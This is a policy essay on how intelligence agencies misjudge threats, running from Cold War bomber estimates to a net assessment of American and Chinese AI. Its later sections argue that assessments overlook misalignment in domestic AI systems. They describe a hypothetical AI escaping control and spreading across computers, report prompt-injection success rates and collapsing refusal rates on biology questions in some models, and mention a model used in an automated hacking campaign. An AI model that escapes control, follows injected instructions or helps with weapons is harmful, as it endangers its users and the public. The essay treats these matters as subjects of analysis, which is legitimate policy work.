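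| Team B, December 1976 | About 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984 | About 235 |
| Iraq, October 2002 | 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons agents | No stockpile |

The bomber estimates relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. Analysts assumed that Moscow would build the bombers because it could, but Soviet leaders gave priority to missiles. The Soviets also encouraged the mistake by flying the same few aircraft past the crowd more than once at a 1955 air show, which led foreign observers to overcount them.

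Fear of a missile gap grew after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing missiles. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, had already ended the bomber scare. Better evidence corrected both worst-case estimates, but only after they had influenced American weapons spending.

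Some people also had reasons to prefer high estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, tended to give the highest ones. Trujillo notes that, in Betts's view, officials can use uncertain intelligence in defence planning to justify policies they already favour.

American defence secretaries then made the opposite error. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter showed that they had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy during the 1960s. His criticism helped bring about Team B, an outside panel, in 1976. The panel had some grounds for accusing the CIA of mirror imaging. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) likewise argues that early Cold War analysts persistently misread the Soviet threat by projecting their own preferences onto Soviet leaders.

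Team B's treatment of missing evidence was much weaker. The panel considered whether the Soviet Union could detect American submarines by some means other than sound, and found no sign that such a system was in use. It found this absence hard to understand because the Soviets had spent so much on research, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system that Americans had failed to recognise.

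Bayes' rule shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the system exists, and that a real one would escape notice 60 percent of the time. If the system doesn't exist, the analyst will certainly find no trace of it.

Chance that the system exists = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13 percent

Finding nothing should lower the estimate from 20 percent to 13 percent. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the estimate would stay at 20 percent rather than rise.

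A lack of evidence does suggest a secret when innocent activity would have left some. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which had recently been a busy field. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Team B had no similar reason to find the lack of evidence suspicious, since it had no reason to expect any if the Soviet Union didn't have the system.

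Analysts were misled by missing evidence again in Iraq. According to The American Interest (2007), the official estimate of October 2002 confidently asserted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors before, so they could read a lack of evidence as successful concealment. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had also found a nuclear programme more advanced than the agencies had believed, and analysts were anxious not to underestimate Iraq again, as Tetlock and Mellers's cycle would predict.

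The agencies also misread some of their evidence. Most of them concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges to enrich uranium for bombs. The tubes were for conventional rockets, as specialists in the Department of Energy had suspected. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the war killed more than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

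### Dangers that analysts missed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet learned of the test still estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. Even their worst case was too optimistic. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American design, and Soviet scientists had moved faster than the analysts thought possible.

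American agencies also failed to see the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its work on them through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. The United States suspected a violation after anthrax killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but it learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. A germ weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from above, so finding no sign of a weapons programme was only weak evidence that the Soviets didn't have one.

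The September 11 attacks killed 2,977 people. Trujillo considers them more a failure of policy than of intelligence. Classified reports between 1998 and 2001 had described bin Laden's ambitions and mentioned possible hijackings and attacks on New York and Washington. The president's daily intelligence briefing discussed the danger on August 6, 2001, yet the cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on al-Qaeda until September 4. Bar puts more weight on a failure of imagination, because the agencies had not been asked to look for plots to use hijacked airliners as weapons. Both accounts can be true, since officials knew who the enemy was but had not prepared for the method it chose.

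A widely recognized danger can still come as a surprise. The Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) quotes an intelligence expert who called the attack exactly the kind of worst case that Israeli officials were supposed to worry about. The center's analysis found that several problems had accumulated among both politicians and intelligence services, and that there was probably no single glaring failure.

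These episodes can't show whether analysts exaggerate dangers more often than they miss them. People remember these cases because the errors were large or the consequences terrible, and nobody has a comparable list of the times analysts were right. Measuring a general tendency requires many judgements that someone can check.

### How well officials judge probabilities

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected such judgements for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. In most classes, more than 90 percent of the students took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy such tests.

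Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

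Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Giving 90 percent to a true statement scores 0.01, while giving it to a false one scores 0.81. Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. If they had been less certain every time, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

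Friedman also tested whether officials lean towards believing whatever they are asked about. He asked some participants how likely it was, for example, that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the same question with the names reversed. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent on average, and they exceeded 100 percent on 244 of them. An official who hears only "Is Iraq building a bomb?" may therefore overestimate the probability. Friedman recommends judging several explanations together. In the Iraq case, that would have meant asking about centrifuges, rockets and other uses for the tubes at the same time.

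This bias could contribute to exaggerated threat assessments, but Friedman's results don't suggest that national security training causes it. A group of 775 people recruited online was about as overconfident as the officials who took the same survey. The study also measured quick intuitions, whereas official estimates go through much more research and review. Friedman describes earlier studies of real intelligence judgements, which had mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time.

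Brief instruction improved participants' scores. Friedman had some of them spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Those who did averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), mostly because they gave more cautious answers. They would still have done better by answering 50 percent throughout.

Overconfidence leads officials to take unnecessary precautions when they are too sure that a danger is real, as in Iraq, and to skip necessary ones when they are too sure that it is remote. Friedman's percentages don't apply directly to surprise attacks, which are much rarer than true statements in a survey. But his results support some inexpensive preparation for events that analysts have ruled out.

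Bar proposes that agencies keep watchlists of improbable but very damaging events, with signs that each is becoming more likely, and accept that many will never happen. Such a list takes few resources and is unlikely to provoke anyone, so it can be worth keeping even when the events on it are far too improbable to justify mobilising an army. Employing a few people with the right skills can be worthwhile for the same reasons. Bar writes that American signals intelligence had only one Japanese linguist until 1937.

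## What does net assessment show about AI in the United States and China?

The danger from a rival's forces depends partly on one's own. Two hundred bombers are a grave threat to a country with no air defences and a smaller one to a country that can shoot most of them down. A threat assessment covers only the bombers, while a net assessment also covers the air defences, the crews who run them, and whether each side is getting better or worse.

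### How the method works

Andrew Marshall developed net assessment at RAND and later at the Pentagon. Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024), in *Net Technical Assessment*, explain that he rejected the usual practice of treating a state as a single rational actor. He wanted analysts to study in detail the many things that affect how a state behaves in practice. In a 1972 memorandum, he described net assessment as a diagnosis of what each side does well and badly, and said it should not recommend force sizes.

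*Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) gives the clearest practical account of the method. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who worked with its practitioners for years, compares the word "net" to net profit, what a company has left after subtracting its costs from its revenue. He thinks governments need the method because intelligence agencies study the rival, the armed forces know American plans, and both guard their secrets.

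In the 1950s, for example, RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat partly because they didn't know that Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that many would have broken down over the Arctic. A few intelligence officials knew this but could not say so for security reasons, and readers in the Pentagon had no way to tell that the analysis was missing anything.

Bracken recommends studying a competition over decades rather than over a news cycle or a presidential term. China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 by 2006. An average increase of about 40 a year might look unremarkable in any single annual report. Opinion often lags behind such changes. After interviewing leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941, the journalist John Gunther wrote that October that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Japan disproved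 this within a few months.

Net assessors also look at the organisations behind the equipment. Bracken writes that Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers took a disproportionate share of the money, so Soviet weapons did not follow an efficient plan for exploiting American weaknesses. An analyst who assumed that each weapon served a careful strategy would have misread Soviet intentions.

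Competitors may also differ in kind, which Bracken calls a strategic asymmetry. In the 1970s, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour market. But it lost customers to Toyota and Nissan, which managed their factories and stocks of parts in a fundamentally different way.

Net assessment uses simple tools: scenarios, war games, trend lines and judgement. Bracken admires a two-hour study of British fighter losses in 1940 that led Britain to stop reinforcing its army in France. He thinks choosing a neglected question often matters more than technique. In the 1970s the strategist Herman Kahn told Pentagon officials that his institute had the world's leading experts on how to end a nuclear war. When one of them objected, Kahn replied that two junior people had spent a couple of days on the question, and that this was more thought than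 the whole department had given it.

This reliance on judgement is also the method's main weakness, because two assessors can draw different conclusions from the same figures. Bracken compares good assessors to investors who make more money than others from the same public information. But investors learn each day what their shares are worth, while a net assessor may wait twenty years to find out whether a forecast was right.

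### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to create the Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and Marshall ran it until 2015. According to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the office's task was to give the defense secretary independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union, covering American disadvantages as well as advantages. The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. It sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that the rest of the department could not block or weaken them.

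Marshall's argument for a new American bomber shows what net assessment could add to a threat assessment, which might have concluded only that Soviet air defences were strong. The Soviet Union had an enormous border and had long spent heavily on defending it against aircraft. Marshall reasoned that a new bomber would push Soviet leaders to spend even more on air defence, which could not harm the United States, and leave them less money for missiles that could.

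Admirers credit the office with foreseeing China's military challenge in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to settle into the existing international order. The claim is hard to check because much of the office's work is classified, so outsiders can't count its failed forecasts. Senator Chuck Grassley doubted that the office was doing its job at all. In February 2025 he asked the Pentagon for details of the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and complained of financial waste.

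Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on March 13, 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his memo reassigned the staff, ended the office's contracts and gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild it around Hegseth's priorities. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from a Singapore research school, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and make miscalculation about China more likely. On October 24, 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. It still exists, with a smaller budget.

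Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a similar body in 2022, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, which also tests the ministry's own thinking. Schmid and colleagues at RAND have adapted the method to single technologies. In their version, an assessor describes the state of the art, measures how countries rank, and uses scenarios to judge what the technology could do for important military objectives. None of these tasks, as they define them, requires asking whether the technology might harm the country that owns it.

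### Comparing American and Chinese AI

A net assessment of AI can start with computing power, because developers need enormous amounts of it to train and run frontier models. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia, an American company, began shipping the H100 in 2022.

Most of the figures in the table come from two publications by the research group Epoch AI: *Geopolitics of AI* and a study of one site, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) supplies the data-centre totals, and TIME reported the gap between language models.

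| Measure | United States | China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI chips from the leading designer in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| A leading data centre, in H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | Cottier and Bye |
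| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Language models | Ahead | Seven months behind on average | TIME |
| AI revenue, with OpenAI and Anthropic together as 100 | 100 | About 10 (six leading firms) | Epoch AI |

China's share of AI computing power is uncertain because some of its chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million and a Chinese share of a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of another 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.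 Adding these raises China's share to between 8 and 9 percent, or to about 13 percent at the top of the range.

Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to China but has much less effect on the American lead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is nearly nine times the power that Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Horinger data centre uses for AI.

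Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite photographs, which show the cooling units on each building. The number and type of units indicate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power its computers can draw. They also used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the company had available when each building opened. They estimated that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

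Their 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent of its capacity. They searched widely for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The next generation of Chinese sites may not be much larger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site for Huawei's newest chips, each with about half the computing power of an H100. The cluster would therefore equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly what Horinger has now.

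Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about four times as many AI chips as Huawei in 2026, each with nearly seven times the computing power on average, giving Nvidia about 26 times Huawei's total output of computing power. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a processor supplied with data. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

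But comparing one chip with another could repeat General Motors' mistake. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, 384 in one system against 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. Its newest chip may also match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar, which matters for some of the work of running a model.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead looks much smaller in models than in chips. According to the website *US vs China*, Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 found a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models. The seven-month lag reported by TIME is also short.

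The gap in computing power can also be expressed in time. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new AI computing capacity in the world doubles every nine months. The United States has acquired about 7.2 times as much capacity as China since 2022, a difference of 2.85 doublings. If China's total doubled every nine months, it would take about 26 months to reach the present American level. That puts China roughly two years behind in computing power, compared with about seven months in models.

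Chinese models may score close to American ones, despite China's having fewer chips, partly because developers can learn from what others publish, so the follower avoids many expensive experiments. Another reason may be that a benchmark tests one copy of a model and doesn't measure how many copies a country has the chips to run. This second explanation supports RAND's argument that total computing power would matter more than matching American models for the economy and for technological leadership. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) made that argument while expecting China to match American models that year. An assessor would therefore call the race nearly even from benchmarks alone or hopeless for China from chips alone.

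Energy is China's clearest advantage. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and an expert told TIME that energy is the input to AI in which America is least competitive. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a new campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. That figure can be used to estimate how many chips the campus could run, but not how many it has.

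The table suggests that China gets less AI computing power from its electricity than the United States does. The United States has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity but about seven times its AI computing power, or roughly three times as much per gigawatt. The comparison is rough because the data-centre figures include buildings used for other work. Everlyn and colleagues also found that earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15.

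American companies have more money to spend. Stanford's AI Index counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion in Chinese AI, though these figures leave out much Chinese state funding. The revenue gap is similar in size, so China's leading AI firms also have much less revenue to reinvest.

Adoption is harder to compare. ByteDance's Doubao, the leading Chinese chatbot, has 345 million monthly users, equal to about a quarter of China's population. American companies usually count users worldwide, so their totals don't show how widely Americans use AI. User counts also don't show whether factories, hospitals or armies have learned to use AI effectively.

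American policy could change several of these figures. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington's choice between making deals with China over export controls and enforcing them strictly. Unlike a threat assessment, which would cover only the chips China ended up with, a net assessment would include the American decision as one of the causes.

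The United States also depends on its rival for chipmaking supplies. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. China also has about 90 percent of the rare earth metals that chipmaking requires.

Over the next two years, the gap in computing power seems more likely to widen than to close. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI put the American share of newly acquired computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026, above the average since 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Huawei site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. Over the same period, new capacity worldwide would more than triple if it kept doubling every nine months. The trend could reverse if Washington loosened its controls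 or if American companies ran short of electricity.

### An example from security analysts

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) extends the comparison to a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when that will happen. It also examines how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that, at least so far, China's AI community has not made AGI a guiding aim the way Silicon Valley has.

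CNAS argues that a country would not dominate the world just by building AGI first. It would also have to use the system for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it would sometimes fail. Similarly, the American lead in chips would add nothing to military strength until the government bought or requisitioned some of the computing power. Five companies own most of it, and they bought it to sell advertising and cloud services as well as to build AI.

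The report gives five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries. It could make an economy more productive, give a government more influence over information, create new military capabilities, change politics at home and abroad, or lead to large-scale misalignment or loss of control. CNAS then considers the choices each government would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both have it.

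These analysts do consider danger from AI systems themselves, but they treat it as one of several ways in which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power, and it has little visible effect on their advice. Of the nine recommendations in the summary, four mention China by name and none mentions misalignment or loss of control. Still, the recommendations to open diplomatic channels on AI and to track when frontier systems pass important levels of performance might help with those dangers.

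Another recommendation is that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This would close the gap with China, and it makes sense if the technology does what its owner wants. But if the Chinese system were misaligned, a stolen copy would be misaligned too.

### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing two rivals can hide a loss that both suffer. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so a war there would hurt both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies as the United States. If losses were proportional to exposure, China would lose 2.7 units for every unit the United States lost. Both countries would be poorer, but the difference between them would move 1.7 units in America's favour.

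A danger that hurt both countries equally would not change the difference between their strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American strength is 80 and Chinese strength is 60. An AI system then escapes control, spreads through the world's computers and lowers each country's strength by 30. The scores are now 50 and 30, and the American lead is still 20. If the assessor divides the scores instead of subtracting them, the American advantage rises from 1.33 to 1.67.

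This can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the United States could add 5 to its strength by skipping some safety tests, but doing so would create a 20 percent chance of an accident in which each country would lose 50. The expected loss from the accident is 10 for each country.

| | American strength | Chinese strength | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the tests | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Skip the tests | 75 | 50 | 25 |

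An official who looks only at the last column will skip the tests and leave the country worse off. Relative strength is the right measure for judging who would win a war, but an official deciding whether to take a gamble that endangers both countries also needs the column for American strength.

### Weaknesses on one's own side

Marshall's defenders can reasonably reply that he never meant assessors to look only at who is ahead. His office had to study American disadvantages and future problems, so an American AI system that its operators can't rely on belongs in a net assessment. Bracken warns that focusing only on rivalry hides other things that should determine strategy. He wants analysts to ask, "Where will current trends in my organization lead if nothing is done?"

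An assessor could treat AI like the Soviet bombers with unreliable engines. The number of chips or models means little without an estimate of how many systems do what their operators want, just as the number of bombers meant little without an estimate of how many would arrive. Misalignment can be worse than engine failure, though, because a misaligned system may harm its owner, while a bomber that breaks down is only useless. If 10 of 100 useful systems stop working, the owner still has 90. If those 10 each do enough damage to offset 3 working systems, the owner is left with the equivalent of 60.

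Misalignment may also endanger one country more than the other. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so it may come to depend on AI sooner and more heavily, and faults in AI systems could then hurt it more. In that case, misalignment would reduce the American lead, so even an analyst who cared only about staying ahead of China would have a reason to study it.

Getting the evidence is the harder problem. RAND's analysts in the 1950s did not know about the bomber engines because a few officials kept the information to themselves. The companies that build American AI models hold much of what is known about the models' faults. They have commercial reasons not to advertise it, and a small office in the Pentagon can't assess weaknesses that nobody reports to it.

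The Pentagon has also struggled to staff the offices that would look for such faults. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the government for Congress, examined the separate office that oversees weapons testing. It found that after large staff cuts in 2025, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

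## How could these habits turn danger from AI into danger from China?

AI can harm Americans no matter who built it. If analysts still warn mainly about China, one possible explanation is that their habits shift their focus from the technology to the country in five steps.

1. Analysts look for an actor with both capability and intent, as in Singer's formula, so they overlook an AI system that has no hostile owner.
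2. Intelligence agencies collect information on foreign states and learn little about the models that American companies build.
3. Analysts can count chips and test scores, so they use them to measure danger.
4. Planners assume the worst about a rival's AI programme but not about their own.
5. Officials conclude that the remedy is a larger lead over the rival.

These steps can mislead even if nobody exaggerates. As a made-up example, suppose AI will do 100 units of harm to the United States over the next ten years, and analysts count only the harm they can connect to an enemy or a rival state.

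| Source of harm | Actual harm | Harm that analysts count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate Chinese attacks | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks by criminals and terrorists | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents and misalignment in Chinese systems | 15 | 15 |
| Accidents and misalignment in American systems | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

In this example, China is the source of 55 of the 100 units of actual harm, but 55 of the 65 that analysts count, or 85 percent, even though every figure they kept is correct. The example assumes that analysts count the faults in Chinese systems because a rival owns those systems, although nobody intended these faults either.

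Documents published between 2021 and 2026 illustrate all five steps, but several of them also contain evidence against the explanation.

### Sorting dangers by actor

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025), written for Congress and the public, lists threats "by actor or perpetrator". It starts with drug traffickers and terrorists, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This arrangement leaves no obvious place for a danger without a perpetrator. AI comes up only in the sections on China and Russia, mostly as something those governments use for weapons, surveillance or propaganda.

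The next edition, from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), sorts threats by type and region and gives AI its own section. The figures below are counts of the word "AI" and show how much changed. They include compounds such as "AI-generated" but exclude headings and the table of contents.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses of "AI" | 15 | 21 |
| In the parts on China | 10 | 1 |
| In the parts on Russia | 5 | 0 |
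| Elsewhere | 0 | 20 |
| Sentences about keeping AI under human control | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions of AI accidents or misalignment | 0 | 0 |

Only five of the 21 uses in 2026 are in a sentence that also names China. Neither edition contains the phrase "loss of control". Both contain the word "alignment", but it refers to cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

In one of its two sentences about human control, the U.S. Intelligence Community says "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The other follows a list of AI uses that includes choosing targets, designing weapons, steering uncrewed vehicles and analysing intelligence. There the agencies say that these uses carry risks, and that careful engineering must reduce the risk of "AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in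 new report* (2026) described this as a special warning about autonomy in warfare. The agencies' wording is broader, because the list includes intelligence work and the first sentence is about AI in general.

Analysts can therefore recognise a danger that no adversary controls. But they say much more about China. They name its aim, to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and its means, which include a large pool of talent, government funding and partnerships abroad. Their two sentences on human control are closer to advice than to an intelligence estimate, and give no example, no probability and no account of how people might lose control.

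Habit is only one possible reason for this. Another is that both editions focus on threats during the next year, which would exclude a danger that analysts expect later. However, the agencies did include China's goal for 2030.

Politics also affects what the assessment covers. Defense One noted that the 2026 edition and the Senate hearing on it barely covered AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence officials had discussed at the equivalent hearing in 2024. Between the two hearings, the Trump administration had dismantled government efforts against misinformation. The habit of looking for hostile actors can't explain why Russia's use of AI for disinformation dropped out, since Russia is a hostile state.

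Readers may also see a rival where the agencies did not describe one. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, praised the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as force multipliers for adversary operations. Yet the assessment's AI section describes no operation by a named adversary. Both reviewers work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and their main complaint was that the assessment underestimated America's enemies.

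### When an unsafe model is Chinese

A fault that nobody intended can still enter a threat assessment if a rival state owns the system. Daniel Remler advised the State Department on AI before joining CNAS, which published his report *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). He examines models from seven leading Chinese developers and divides the risks into six groups: stronger Chinese armed forces, help for hostile groups, control of information, Chinese systems spreading through other countries' software, industrial dominance and economic leverage. He explicitly limits his framework to risks that "flow from CCP [Chinese Communist Party] rule" and leaves uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems mostly to other researchers.

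Much of Remler's evidence nevertheless concerns ordinary safety faults. American government testers found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American ones to follow malicious instructions. When some Chinese companies moved to models that reason at length before answering, the new models' safeguards were much weaker. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98 percent to 6 percent, and that of ByteDance's from 96 percent to 7 percent.

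The Chinese government need not have wanted any of this. Remler himself writes that widespread use of Chinese AI creates risks "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A model that obeys a stranger's instructions endangers its user and gives criminals an opportunity, but it becomes part of a threat from China because its developer is Chinese.

Analysts have good reasons to care who made an AI model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy privately. When a hacker who was probably Chinese used an American model for an almost fully automated hacking campaign, the model's developer, Anthropic, was able to document what happened. Remler points out that nobody could track or cut off a Chinese model running on the hacker's own computers. Chinese rules also require companies to report security flaws to the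 government before making them public, which could let Chinese spies exploit a flaw first.

Similarly, the 2025 threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discusses a possible laboratory accident in its section on China. That section reports the CIA's view that COVID-19 more likely came from research than from nature, along with Beijing's censorship of doctors and refusal to cooperate with investigators. The subject belongs there because the government's conduct made the outbreak more dangerous for other countries. But because the assessment is arranged by perpetrator, it would have had no section for the same accident in an American laboratory.

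Comparing Chinese models with American ones can also obscure where most of the harm would come from. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the model will read, such as an email. Remler reports that nearly 77 percent of attempts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27 percent against OpenAI's o1-preview. Both models are old now, but the figures still illustrate the problem.

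Suppose an American company gives 90 percent of its work to the American model and 10 percent to the Chinese one, and attackers make 900 attempts on the American model and 100 on the Chinese one.

Successful attacks on the American model = 900 × 0.27 = 243

Successful attacks on the Chinese model = 100 × 0.77 = 77

The American model is much safer than the Chinese one, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the successful attacks. The Chinese model would account for most of them only if it did more than about 26 percent of the work. An analyst who reported that the Chinese model was nearly three times as vulnerable would be right, but a company that responded only by banning it would still face most of the successful attacks.

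### Who studies American models

The legal definition of foreign intelligence gives an analyst at an intelligence agency a clear reason to collect information on DeepSeek and little authority to collect it on OpenAI. This limit would remain even if every analyst worried more about American models than Chinese ones.

Think tanks have no such limit, so their choices are better evidence of habit. Remler chose to study China, but partly because he thinks other researchers neglect it. He found that the most rigorous tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons consistently left out Chinese models. One test in February 2026 covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He writes that Britain's AI Security Institute has never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. The US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or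 months late.

This is nearly the reverse of what the five-step explanation predicts. Outsiders know a good deal about faults in American models, because American companies document some of them and independent researchers look for more. But the people who know about these faults seldom write threat assessments. Remler complains that the groups working on export controls, trade promotion and AI safety rarely talk to one another. An assessment written by any one of them would have that group's blind spots.

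Remler's proposals would improve testing, but only of foreign models. He wants the government to write guidelines for American companies that host models from "foreign adversary entities". The companies would check whether users can bypass a model's safeguards through prompts and whether the model contains hidden backdoors. He also wants national laboratories to test Chinese models in secret for their ability to plan military operations, carry out cyber attacks and design biological weapons.

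The same laboratories could run those tests on American models. Secrecy would be useful there too, since someone might learn how to make a biological weapon from a public test of how well a model designs one.

### Chips and scores as measures of danger

Analysts who can't measure a danger directly may measure something related to it. In its section on AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community devotes a paragraph to advanced chips, which it says the most advanced AI research depends on. But counting chips doesn't show how reliable the resulting AI systems are.

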